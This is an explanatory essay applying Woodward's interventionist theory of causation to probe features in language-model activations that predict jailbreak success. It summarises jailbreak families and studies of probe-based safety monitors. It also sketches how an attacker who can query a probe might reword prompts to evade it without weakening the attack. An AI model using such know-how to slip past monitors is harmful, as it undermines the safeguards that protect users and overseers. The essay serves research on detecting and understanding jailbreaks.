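# When a feature that predicts jailbreak success counts as a cause of it: Woodward's interventionist account applied to language model activations

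## Jailbreaks, activations and the two kinds of test

Developers train language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks succeed and others fail, and the difference often shows inside the model before it produces the first word of its answer. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to detect this difference. Each classifier takes the numbers that the model has computed by the end of the prompt and returns a probability that the model will comply.

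When the classifier gives one of these prompts a high probability of success and the model complies, whatever the classifier detected was present in the model before it complied. It may have helped cause the compliance, or it may only have accompanied the cause. On the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. Applying this account to a language model requires knowing what inside the model can be changed.

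### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program builds the answer by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the end of the text and running the model on the result.

Each run passes through a stack of layers. At every token position the model starts from a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes an update and adds it to the vector, leaving in the sum what was there before:

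h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, while a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the updates from the layer's two parts, attention and a small neural network called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the starting vector and all the updates so far. The stream does no processing itself, but each later layer takes its input from it. From here on, an activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position.

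Within a layer, attention draws on the current position and all earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, while the MLP draws only on the current position. Information therefore moves only forward through the text, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt.

That is one reason researchers so often measure there. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, worked mainly with a small model that has 28 layers, 2,048 numbers in each vector and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. For every question, Kazei recorded the vector at the last prompt position before the first layer and after each of the 28 layers. The model has generated nothing at that point, and a single matrix multiplication turns the final vector into the scores that determine the first token of the answer.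 A signal taken later, from the answer itself, might only show that the model has already begun to refuse or to write harmful text.

### Refusal and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text, a task that does not specifically teach it to refuse harmful requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards by fine-tuning it on examples of safe behaviour and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide further changes to its weights. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, citing the International AI Safety Report, reports that many developers also filter the inputs and outputs of the released product. Refusal here means that the model itself declines a request, so blocking by these external filters does not count.

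Safety training leaves gaps that people have found many ways to exploit. The jailbreaks that *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists include role-play, which gives the model a persona exempt from the rules, and obfuscation, which hides the request in another format. Other attackers write in languages that safety training covered poorly, fill a long prompt with examples of compliance, or use automated searches to find effective wording. This variety is a reason not to assume that all jailbreaks act on a model in the same way.

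*SoK* (2026), a review of the field, states the definition formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse, and applies a transformation T to get the jailbreak prompt T(P). A judge then evaluates the model's response together with P, and returns true if the response fulfils the harmful intent and false otherwise. The judge never receives T(P), because the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition.

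Compliance, the outcome whose causes are in question, is therefore judged on the whole answer, often by another language model. Any errors in those judgments pass into every classifier trained on them. An experiment that scores only the first token does not measure compliance, because the start of an answer is an unreliable guide to the rest. Kazei could make the small model begin every answer like a refusal by altering its activations, but only about a third of those answers ended up as refusals. In the others, the model went on to answer anyway. These were refusals of questions that the model could not answer correctly, and harmful requests may behave differently.

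### Directions, features and probes

An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Researchers look for a direction in this space that stands for "this request is harmful", rather than a single number, because the individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that interact with it to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

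A direction is a vector r of length one. The projection of an activation h onto r is r·h = r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + …, which measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In two dimensions, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), the projection is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. A common way to find a refusal direction is to average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, subtract the average over prompts that it answers, and scale the result to length one. The projection onto this direction tends to be higher when the model is about to refuse.

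It is unsettled how much of what a model computes lies along straight directions like this. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite considerable evidence for representations that are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. Because of this uncertainty, "feature" here means any function of the activations proposed as a candidate cause, whether a projection or something more complicated. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for structures that are already causally relevant to the expression of some concept. The wider sense is better here because, under their definition, calling something a feature would already settle the question of this report.

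A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight in w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88 and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of prompts labelled by whether the model complied.

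The weights w of a linear probe also define a direction. Dividing w by its length gives a unit vector, and w·h is the projection of h onto that vector, multiplied by the length of w. So training a linear probe for jailbreak success also gives a direction in which to push the model's activations. Non-linear probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. They can detect patterns that no single direction captures, and for them the candidate cause is the output of the probe as a whole.

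### Reading an activation and changing it

Researchers can test a feature in two ways. In the predictive test, the researcher runs the unaltered model on many prompts, records the feature for each, has a judge grade the answers, and checks how well the feature predicts the grade on prompts held back from training. In the interventional test, the researcher alters the activation partway through a run, lets the remaining layers compute from the altered value, and sees whether the answer changes.

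Researchers alter activations in three main ways. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along a direction. Activation patching replaces the activation, or only its component along a direction, with the value from a run on another prompt. In each case the experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the edit and keep everything else fixed, which doctors and economists can almost never do. It is harder to establish that an edit changes only what it is meant to change, and Woodward's definition of an intervention is meant to address this problem.

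A number can reliably forecast compliance even if changing the number would not change compliance. Philosophers' stock example of this is the barometer. A falling barometer predicts a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both the fall of the needle and the storm. Papineau (1978) observed that the rain would have followed the drop in pressure even if the barometer had not fallen. Now suppose an experimenter moves the needle by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that the experimenter must set the dial without regard to the actual pressure, for instance by following a randomizing device. Storms then come as often after a low setting as after a high one, so the barometer fails the interventional test even though it passes the predictive one.

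A feature of a language model could be in the same position. Suppose a role-play prompt has two separate effects on the activations. One leads to compliance, and the other only shifts the projection onto some direction r. A probe could then learn to predict compliance from r, even though pushing the activations along r would not affect compliance.

The comparison slightly overstates the sceptic's case. A barometer plays no part in producing the weather, whereas an activation lies on the path from prompt to answer, in a vector from which all later layers take their input. But a layer need not respond to everything in that vector. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, often works with a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions out of the hundreds or thousands available. Information can be present in the residual stream without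 any later layer using it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, came close to moving the needle in a language model. Their model judged factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive, and a linear probe for truth took its input from the activations at the last prompt token. They split the activations into many small components and ranked these twice, by how strongly the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's own answer was to them. The two rankings had only about 12% of their top entries in common. Then the researchers removed components and counted how many answers flipped:

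| Components removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on how many |
| High in the probe's ranking only | about 6% |
| Chosen at random | about 1% |

Removing the components that ranked high for the probe alone moved the probe's output much further than removing the shared ones did, but changed far fewer answers. It still changed 6% of them, more than removing random components did. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the components on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to about 12% for the shared components against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The components that mattered mainly to the probe look more like weak causes of the answer than like a barometer's needle, which has no influence on the weather.

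Patching an activation can also change a model's answer when probes recover little from it, so a poor probe score does not prove that the activation has no effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments on vision models that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the positions where the objects were, but patching those positions flipped the answer. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the same positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

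### Three questions

For a feature that a probe has found, it helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Does the feature predict compliance?
2. Does changing the feature change compliance?
3. Do real jailbreaks work by changing the feature?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly warn against conflating such questions in *Position*, using refusal as their worked example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, they argue, we can conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes refusal, we can conclude that intervening there has this effect under the conditions tested, but not yet that the layer holds the mechanism of refusal or that the result will carry over to new jailbreaks.

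The gap between the second and third questions is the easier one to miss. If steering along some direction makes a model comply with requests it had refused, the answer to the second question is yes, at least for those requests and that steering strength. But a role-play prompt might leave the projection onto that direction unchanged and produce compliance by another route. Similarly, cutting off a car's fuel will stop it, but drivers normally use the brake. To answer yes to the third question, one has to show that the jailbreak shifts the feature and that this shift accounts for at least part of the compliance that follows.

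Someone who attacks a model through its prompts alone cannot set an activation to a chosen value. A prompt affects the feature only through the model's own layers, and it changes many other things along the way. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can set the activation directly, including to values that no prompt would produce.

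## Prediction: what an accurate probe establishes

Kirch and colleagues first posted their study in November 2024 and have revised it since. They rewrote 300 harmful requests using 35 attack methods and ran the prompts on five models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma-7b-it, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. An automatic grader from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing attacks on language models, marked whether each answer complied with the request.

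The paper's appendix shows that its total of 10,800 jailbreak attempts includes the 300 original requests with no attack applied. The other 10,500 prompts come from applying 35 attacks to each request, so each request appears in 36 versions.

Most attacks in the study by Kirch and colleagues failed. The median success rate across the methods was between 2% and 10% for four of the models and about 26% for Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning. A classifier that always predicted failure would be right most of the time without detecting anything. The researchers therefore balanced the data so that half of the prompts were successful jailbreaks and guessing would score 50%. They trained the probes on 80% of the balanced data and tested them on the other 20%, with every attack method present in both parts.

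### Accuracy on familiar attacks

Kirch and colleagues compared a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of eight units, and a small transformer. Each probe took the activation at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. The probes predicted more than 80% of outcomes correctly for the two Llama models and Ministral, and at least 70% for Gemma.

Probes trained on single layers were slightly more accurate at greater depth. A probe trained on one layer also worked on neighbouring layers without retraining, and it worked better on later layers than on earlier ones. That fits the way updates accumulate in the residual stream.

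The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In an earlier workshop version, Kirch and colleagues studied only Gemma, with probes on layer 17 of 28. The linear probe was right on 93% of 440 test prompts and the MLP on 87%. The best attack on Gemma also had a different success rate in each version, 83% in the workshop version and 35% in the later one.

Training and test prompts also had requests in common. Kirch and colleagues describe a random split and don't mention keeping versions of the same request together. Each request had so many versions that nearly every request in the test set will have appeared in training in another version. Models answer some harmful requests more readily than others, so a probe could gain accuracy by recognising requests from the training data.

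### Accuracy on new attacks

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes would work on unfamiliar attacks. They took the ten most successful attack methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Mean accuracy on the held-out method was below 70% for most models, and accuracy on individual methods was often below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Ministral was the exception, with a mean clearly above 70% for every kind of probe.

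The workshop version gives exact mean accuracies for Gemma of 64% for linear probes and 59% for MLPs over nine held-out methods. Each test set was small, with 62 to 202 prompts. For an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/n), or about 6 percentage points with 62 prompts, so a score of 40% on the smallest set could be due to chance. But the means are based on 1,076 prompts in total, and both are too far above 50% to be sampling noise.

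Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different, non-linear features of prompts. The transfer results are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. On Gemma, the linear probes beat the MLPs on both familiar and new attacks, so support for non-linear features has to come mainly from other evidence, particularly the researchers' probe-guided interventions.

Some probes do transfer well. *BASIS* (2026) describes probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model is processing for someone else. Probes trained on one of six attack types worked well on the other five. Their log-loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was typically between 0.15 and 0.27, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. But this experiment supported the choice of a probe that detects whether an injection is present, and such a probe may not be able to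 predict which attacks will succeed.

### A probe that only recognises the attack

Poor transfer has another possible explanation, which a made-up example brings out. Suppose there are two families of attack, A and B, with 100 prompts each. Family A succeeds 70% of the time and family B 10%. That makes 80 successes and 120 failures. To balance the labels, a researcher keeps all the successes and draws 80 of the failures at random, which on average gives these numbers:

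| Family | Successes | Failures before balancing | Failures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 60 |

A probe that detects only a prompt's family would predict success for every prompt in A and failure for every prompt in B. It would be right about the 70 successes in A and the 60 failures in B, so its accuracy would be 130/160, or 81%. But it would give every prompt within a family the same prediction, so it couldn't distinguish the prompts that work from those that don't.

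Balancing removes the advantage of always predicting failure, but family and success remain linked. In this example, the choice of family affects compliance, but the trace of the family that the probe detects may be a side effect, like the barometer's needle, that doesn't itself affect compliance.

The workshop figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the probe's accuracy could come from recognizing the attack method. The nine best attacks on Gemma had success rates from 10% to 83%, and the size of the test set implies about 1,100 successes overall. A classifier given only the name of the attack method, and predicting success for the eight methods above 10%, would score about 78% on the balanced data. The linear probe did clearly better, at 93%, but the attack method alone could account for about two thirds of its lead over the 50% expected from guessing.

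The workshop version plots Gemma's activations, and the prompts cluster by attack method, so the method was easy to detect at the point where the probes took their input. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes might have learned to predict attack types instead of success. They answer that the interventions worked, at least for the MLP probes.

A probe that detected only the attack method would give every prompt from a held-out method the same prediction and score exactly 50% on balanced data. The probes averaged 64% and 59%, so they had learned something more. They may have learned a general feature of successful jailbreaks, or they may have learned which requests the model tends to answer, since the held-out method used the same 300 requests as the others. A probe that scores well below 50% must have detected some difference between prompts that was associated with success in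 the training attacks and with failure in the new one.

Several further tests would help to separate these explanations:

- **Ranking within a method.** Take a random success and a random failure from the same attack method, and ask how often the probe gives the success the higher score. A probe that detects only the method would be at 50%. This test would also catch a probe that ranks the prompts of a new method correctly but puts nearly all of them on the same side of its threshold, which looks like guessing if one measures only accuracy.
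- **A separate probe for each method.** If attacks work through different features, each probe should do well on its own method and badly on the rest. If the original probe had only recognised methods, the separate probes might do no better than chance even on their own. Data would be short, though: a method that succeeds 4% of the time yields only 12 successes from 300 requests.
- **New requests as well as new methods.** Accuracy that survives both changes cannot come from recognising either.

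Even if a probe passed all of these tests, it would show only that the activations contain general information about jailbreak success, not that this information helps cause the success.

### Decoding, use and causation

An accurate probe can prompt three different claims:

1. Jailbreak success can be decoded from the activations.
2. The model uses the information that the probe decodes.
3. The feature causes compliance.

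A probe's accuracy on held-back prompts supports the claim that the activations carry information that predicts jailbreak success. Showing that the model uses this information requires evidence that later layers respond to it, and even that would not establish that the feature causes the jailbreak to succeed. Suppose an attack asks for the answer in an unusual format and often succeeds. A probe might predict success from a feature that represents the format. Later layers would use that feature to produce the right kind of text, but removing it might change only the layout of the answer, not whether the model complies.

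Researchers warned about these gaps well before anyone applied probes to jailbreaks. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, in which they trained probes on random labels. Joshi and colleagues recount that the probes could fit these labels too, so high accuracy might reflect what the probe had memorised and be weak evidence about the model. In the Gemma data, each activation has 3,072 numbers, while the training set had about 1,760 prompts. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones, so only accuracy on held-back prompts counts.

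One could adapt the idea to jailbreaks by shuffling the success labels among prompts that use the same attack method, then training and testing a new probe. Each method would keep its success rate, but nothing else about a prompt would predict its label. Any remaining accuracy above 50% would come from recognising the method.

Control tasks address the first claim. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested the second with amnesic probing. They took the activations of BERT, an early language model, removed the information that a probe relied on, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How easily a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it. Belinkov (2022) later reviewed the promises and shortcomings of probing in *Probing Classifiers*. By then researchers were familiar with the central problem, which is that a probe's score reflects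 both what the activations contain and what the probe has learned from its labels.

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, proposed a way to separate what the language model learned from what the probe learned. They trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid, showing it only the robot's first and last positions. They then trained a probe to recover the positions in between, and a second probe on the same activations with labels computed under different rules for what the commands do. If the alternative labels are at least as easy for a probe to learn, but the first probe is more accurate, the difference must come from what the language model learned.

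This method works because Jin and Rinard know the exact rules behind their data and can replace them with others. Nobody has such rules for jailbreaks. Even in the grid world, the method shows what a model has learned to represent, but not whether the model uses it.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest is association, the next is intervention, and the highest is the counterfactual, a question about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one.

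In the refusal example, y is whether the model refuses and h is a representation inside it. The associational question is whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), that is, whether knowing h changes the probability of refusal. The interventional question concerns p(y | do(h := h̃)), the probability of refusal when "do" indicates that an experimenter has set h to the value h̃ rather than merely observed it.

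The two attack families show how far apart these quantities can be. Let the feature be 1 for prompts in A and 0 for prompts in B, and suppose that it has no effect on compliance:

| Level | Question about refusal | Answer in the two-family example, for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Compliance is 70% where the feature is 1 and 10% where it is 0 |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Compliance is 40% over all 200 prompts, whether one sets the feature to 1 or to 0 |
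| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, would a different activation have led to refusal? | A successful prompt from A would have succeeded with the feature at 0 too |

Predictive tests measure the 60-point difference in the first row. Collecting more prompts would leave that difference at about 60 points and the effect of setting the feature at zero.

Pearl's method for evaluating a counterfactual has three steps, which are to infer the background conditions from the actual case, change the variable in question, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary activation patching carries out only the second step. That seems too strict for some edits to a language model. The experimenter has the weights and the prompt and can fix the random choices made while generating the answer, so rerunning the model with one activation replaced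 does show what would have happened with that replacement. It is harder to say what change in a feature the replacement makes, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

They also ran a pilot study of how often researchers word their claims at a higher level than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and assigned each claim one level for its method and another for its language. A linear probe counted as association, an ablation as intervention, and wording such as "the model encodes X" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used language above the level of their method. The gap was two levels in 23 cases, typically when researchers reported a probe result as something the model "encodes".

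The figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations with human oversight, and humans fact-checked only 43 of the claims. When seven language models repeated the classification, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement about the level of the language fell short of the target set in advance. The scoring also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Excluding gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit" lowered the share to 47%.

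The word "encodes" is also ambiguous. The scoring guide places it at the highest level, but a checklist for authors in the same appendix gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can decode something. Joshi and colleagues say that the study measures how readers might interpret the wording, and should not count as evidence that the findings are unreliable. It supports the modest conclusion that readers should judge what a probing paper has established by its experiment rather than its verbs.

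### Prediction without causation

A predictive feature is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to block harmful answers needs a warning before the answer goes out, and a feature can provide one without causing the answer, just as a barometer helps predict storms without causing them. Probes also take little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a linear probe that uses activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. About 1.4% of attacks got past it, and versions with fewer layers did worse. The probe was almost as robust as a separate classifier built on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its errors overlapped less with those of external classifiers than those classifiers' errors overlapped with each other, so combining the probe with an external classifier caught more attacks. In *Building Production-Ready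 Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes also performed comparably to classifiers made from language models, with a fraction of the computation. Every method tested still missed more than 1% of adversarial attacks.

A probe's accuracy on balanced data can overstate how reliable its alarms would be in use. On Gemma, the linear probe in the workshop version of Kirch and colleagues' paper caught 210 of 223 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 20 of 217 failed ones. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed, the median for the attack methods in that study. Among 1,000 attempts, the probe would then flag about 38 of the 40 successes and 88 of the 960 failures, so only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. Flagging a failed attack may do little harm, but the test data contained only harmful requests, so these figures don't measure how often the probe would flag ordinary questions.

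Alarms also fail when the attacks change. A company can retrain its probe on new methods if it has labelled examples of them. An attacker who can test prompts against the probe is harder to stop, and in that case it starts to matter whether the feature causes compliance. In the two-family example, the attacker could reword the prompts in A until the probe classified them as B, without making them less effective, because the feature did not affect compliance. If compliance had depended on the feature, the same rewording would have weakened the attack, unless the attack had another way to succeed.

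## Intervention and causal relevance in Woodward's account

An attacker who rewords a prompt to get past a probe needs to know what would happen to compliance if the feature changed. Woodward defines causation in terms of what would happen under such changes. His account is one of several manipulability theories, which treat causes as means of changing their effects. He developed it at length in *Making Things Happen* (2003), after an earlier version in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997). The hard part is specifying which ways of changing a cause count as interventions.

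### Why free action is not enough

Earlier theories of this kind relied on human agency. Menzies and Price (1993) proposed, roughly, that A causes B if a free agent could effectively bring about B by bringing about A. Woodward's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples.

Suppose the experimenter who moves the barometer's needle checks the air pressure first and chooses a low setting whenever the pressure is low. Storms still follow low settings, even though the experimenter chooses them freely. Now suppose an experimenter gives some patients a drug that has no effect of its own, but being treated makes them recover more often through the placebo effect. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even if the experimenter chose the patients without regard to their health.

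Agency theories of causation also have trouble with events that people cannot control. Menzies and Price considered the claim that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Since nobody can move the plates, they explained the claim by appealing to seismologists' simulations, which people can manipulate. But small models often leave out processes that become important at full scale. A simulation is a guide to the earthquake only if the same causes operate in both, so this explanation already relies on the notion of cause.

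Woodward drops the human agent from the definition of an intervention and considers only the causal history of the change. A natural process can therefore count as an intervention, and a researcher's deliberate edit to a language model can fail to count as one.

### The conditions on an intervention

Let X be the candidate cause, Y the outcome, and I the variable that represents the manipulation. The encyclopedia entry gives four conditions, M1 to M4, for I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y. In the table, X is whether a patient takes a drug, Y is whether the patient recovers, and I is the experimenter's assignment of the drug.

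| Condition | Requirement | A trial that violates only this condition |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on its earlier causes | A coin toss decides who receives the drug, but some patients also take it from their own supply |
| M2 | I does not directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X | A coin toss decides who receives the drug, and receiving it helps patients recover through the placebo effect |
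| M3 | No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X | The doctor gives the drug to the patients who are least ill |
| M4 | I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y | A coin toss decides who receives the drug, but nurses take those patients off another medicine that was helping them |

The distinction between M2 and M4 depends on which variables the researcher includes in the model. The placebo effect counts as a direct effect of the assignment only if the model has no variable for the patient's expectations. If the researcher adds one, the assignment counts as changing another cause of recovery, which violates M4.

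*Making Things Happen* arranges the conditions differently. I1 requires that I causes X. I2 requires that, for some values of I, X depends on I alone. I3 requires that every causal path from I to Y goes through X, which excludes both the placebo effect and the withdrawn medicine. I4 requires that I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a path bypassing X, which excludes the doctor who favours healthier patients.

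I4 also covers correlations that have no causal explanation. Suppose an experimenter raises the dose every week through the spring, while warmer weather helps patients recover. The dosing schedule doesn't affect the weather, and the two need not share a cause, but the experimenter would still attribute the effect of the season to the drug. Woodward had included a similar condition in 1997 because he rejected the principle that all correlations have causal explanations. He remarked that the condition would be unnecessary if that principle were true.

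Violating M1 is less serious than violating the other conditions. Patients with their own supply may be sicker than the rest, so comparing everyone who took the drug with everyone who didn't would mislead. But comparing patients by the result of the coin toss would still be informative. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007) call manipulations of this kind soft interventions. The encyclopedia's example is an experiment that gives people random amounts of money on top of what they already earn. Steering a language model similarly adds to the projection the prompt has already produced.

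Violating M2 or M4 is more serious, because the outcome may then change for a reason unrelated to X. A manipulation is called fat-handed if it changes other causes of the outcome along with its target, as happened when the nurses withdrew the second medicine.

### Observing a feature and setting it

A small model with made-up numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Let Z be 1 if a jailbreak prompt uses role-play, X be 1 if some feature of the activations is high, and Y be 1 if the model complies. Role-play affects both the feature and compliance, but the feature has no effect on compliance:

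- P(Z=1) = 0.4
- P(X=1 | Z=1) = 0.9 and P(X=1 | Z=0) = 0.2
- P(Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.6 and P(Y=1 | Z=0) = 0.1, whatever the value of X

Consider first a researcher who only observes. The feature is high in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48% of prompts. Role-play prompts make up 0.36/0.48 = 75% of these, so

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475.

Among prompts where the feature is low, only 0.04/0.52, or about 7.7%, use role-play. The same calculation gives P(Y=1 | X=0) ≈ 0.138. Compliance is therefore more than three times as likely when the feature is high, so the feature could be useful to a probe that predicts compliance.

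Now suppose the researcher sets the feature to 1 by an intervention. The feature no longer depends on role-play, so learning its value reveals nothing about the prompt. Role-play prompts still make up 40% of the total:

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

Setting the feature to 0 also gives 0.30, so the causal effect is zero. The next table adds two flawed experiments on the same model. In one, the researcher sets the feature to 1 for role-play prompts and to 0 for all others, which violates M3. In the other, the edit that sets the feature to 1 also disturbs something else in the activations, and that disturbance adds 20 percentage points to the compliance rate.

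| Procedure | Compliance with X=1 | Compliance with X=0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing X | 47.5% | 13.8% | 33.7 points |
| Intervening on X | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Setting X to match Z | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Fat-handed edit | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

A badly designed manipulation can be more misleading than observation alone. For example, setting the feature to match role-play produces a larger spurious difference than observing the feature does.

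Confounding can also exaggerate a real effect. Suppose a high feature raises compliance by 10 percentage points for every kind of prompt. The observed compliance rates become 57.5% when the feature is high and 13.8% when it is low, a difference of almost 44 points. Intervening to set the feature high or low gives 40% and 30%. The feature is a cause in this case, but most of its predictive power comes from role-play.

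### Total, direct and contributing causes

The encyclopedia defines the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x as a difference:

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

B stands for the background circumstances, meaning the values of the other causes of Y. These matter because the same change in X can have different effects in different circumstances. For example, striking a match produces a flame in air but not in a vacuum. Where chance plays a part, expected values of Y replace single values.

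Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, calls X a total cause of Y if and only if some intervention on X alone would change Y, for some values of the other variables. He divides this into a sufficient condition (SC), that X causes Y if there are possible interventions on X under which X and Y would be correlated, and a necessary condition (NC), that X causes Y only if there are such interventions.

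A total effect can hide causes that work against each other. In an example that Woodward takes from Hesslow (1976), birth control pills promote thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. Let B be 1 for a woman who takes the pill and P be 1 if she becomes pregnant, and simplify by supposing that exactly the women who don't take the pill become pregnant. Let T be the number of thromboses per thousand women:

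- P = 1 − B
- T = 2B + 2P

Without the pill, B = 0 and P = 1, so T = 2. With the pill, B = 1 and P = 0, so T is still 2. Intervening on the pill alone does not change the rate, so the pill is not a total cause of thrombosis. But if a second intervention holds P at 0, taking the pill raises the rate from 0 to 2.

Woodward defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while independent interventions hold every other variable in V fixed at some value. The pill is a direct cause of thrombosis relative to the set containing B, P and T.

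Whether the pill is a direct cause depends on which variables are in the set. Suppose the pill acts through a clotting factor C, and a researcher adds C to the set. Changing B while C and P are both held fixed no longer changes T, so the pill is no longer a direct cause. It is still a contributing cause, meaning that it affects thrombosis along at least one route. The researcher can test the route through C by varying B with P held fixed, and the route through P by varying B with C held fixed.

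Like the pill, an activation in an early layer can be a direct cause of the model's answer only relative to a set of variables that leaves out the later layers. Researchers usually want to know whether the activation is a total cause, or a contributing cause along some route. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes along a given route.

An edit that leaves compliance unchanged doesn't prove that the feature plays no part in producing it, because the feature's effects may cancel out. Backup mechanisms raise the same problem. The encyclopedia describes a gene complex that produces a trait and a second complex that takes over if the first is inactive. Inactivating only the first leaves the trait in place, but a geneticist can show that the trait depends on it by keeping the second inactive while varying the first. Similarly, if a language model had two refusal mechanisms and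 either could replace the other, an experimenter would have to keep one inactive to see the effect of the other.

Claims about particular events need another notion, called actual causation. Suppose one gunman shoots and kills a victim, while a second stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The victim would have died anyway, but the first gunman's shot still caused the death. Interventionists can reach this verdict by holding fixed that the second gunman did not shoot, in which case the victim would have survived without the first shot. Similarly, a feature might have caused a particular jailbreak to succeed even if the prompt would have succeeded another way without it.

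### How little causal relevance requires

Woodward's definition of a total cause requires only "some intervention" and "some values of the other variables", so a feature is causally relevant to compliance if a single genuine intervention on it changes the probability of compliance on a single prompt.

A feature can therefore be causally relevant even if its average effect is zero. Suppose that raising a feature increases compliance from 20% to 50% on role-play prompts and reduces it from 50% to 20% on foreign-language prompts. With equal numbers of each, overall compliance is 35% both before and after the edit. A researcher who measured only the overall rate would find no effect, but would be wrong to conclude that the feature was irrelevant.

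One well-designed experiment with a clear effect is enough to support such a claim, but even a hundred null results would not refute it, because the feature might still have an effect at some other strength or on some other kind of prompt. Features of little interest can also count as causally relevant. If the removals by Tiwari and colleagues were genuine interventions, even the randomly chosen components, taken together, were causally relevant to the model's answers, because removing them occasionally flipped an answer.

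Woodward acknowledges that the basic claim establishes only that a relationship is causal rather than merely correlational. Someone who wants to control Y will also want to know which changes to X change Y, by how much, and in what circumstances, and how stable and specific the relationship is.

### Woodward's interventions and Pearl's

Pearl starts with one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and an error term. The error term stands for everything the model leaves out. To intervene on X, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. In a diagram, this removes every arrow pointing into X. The calculation of P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) above followed this procedure.

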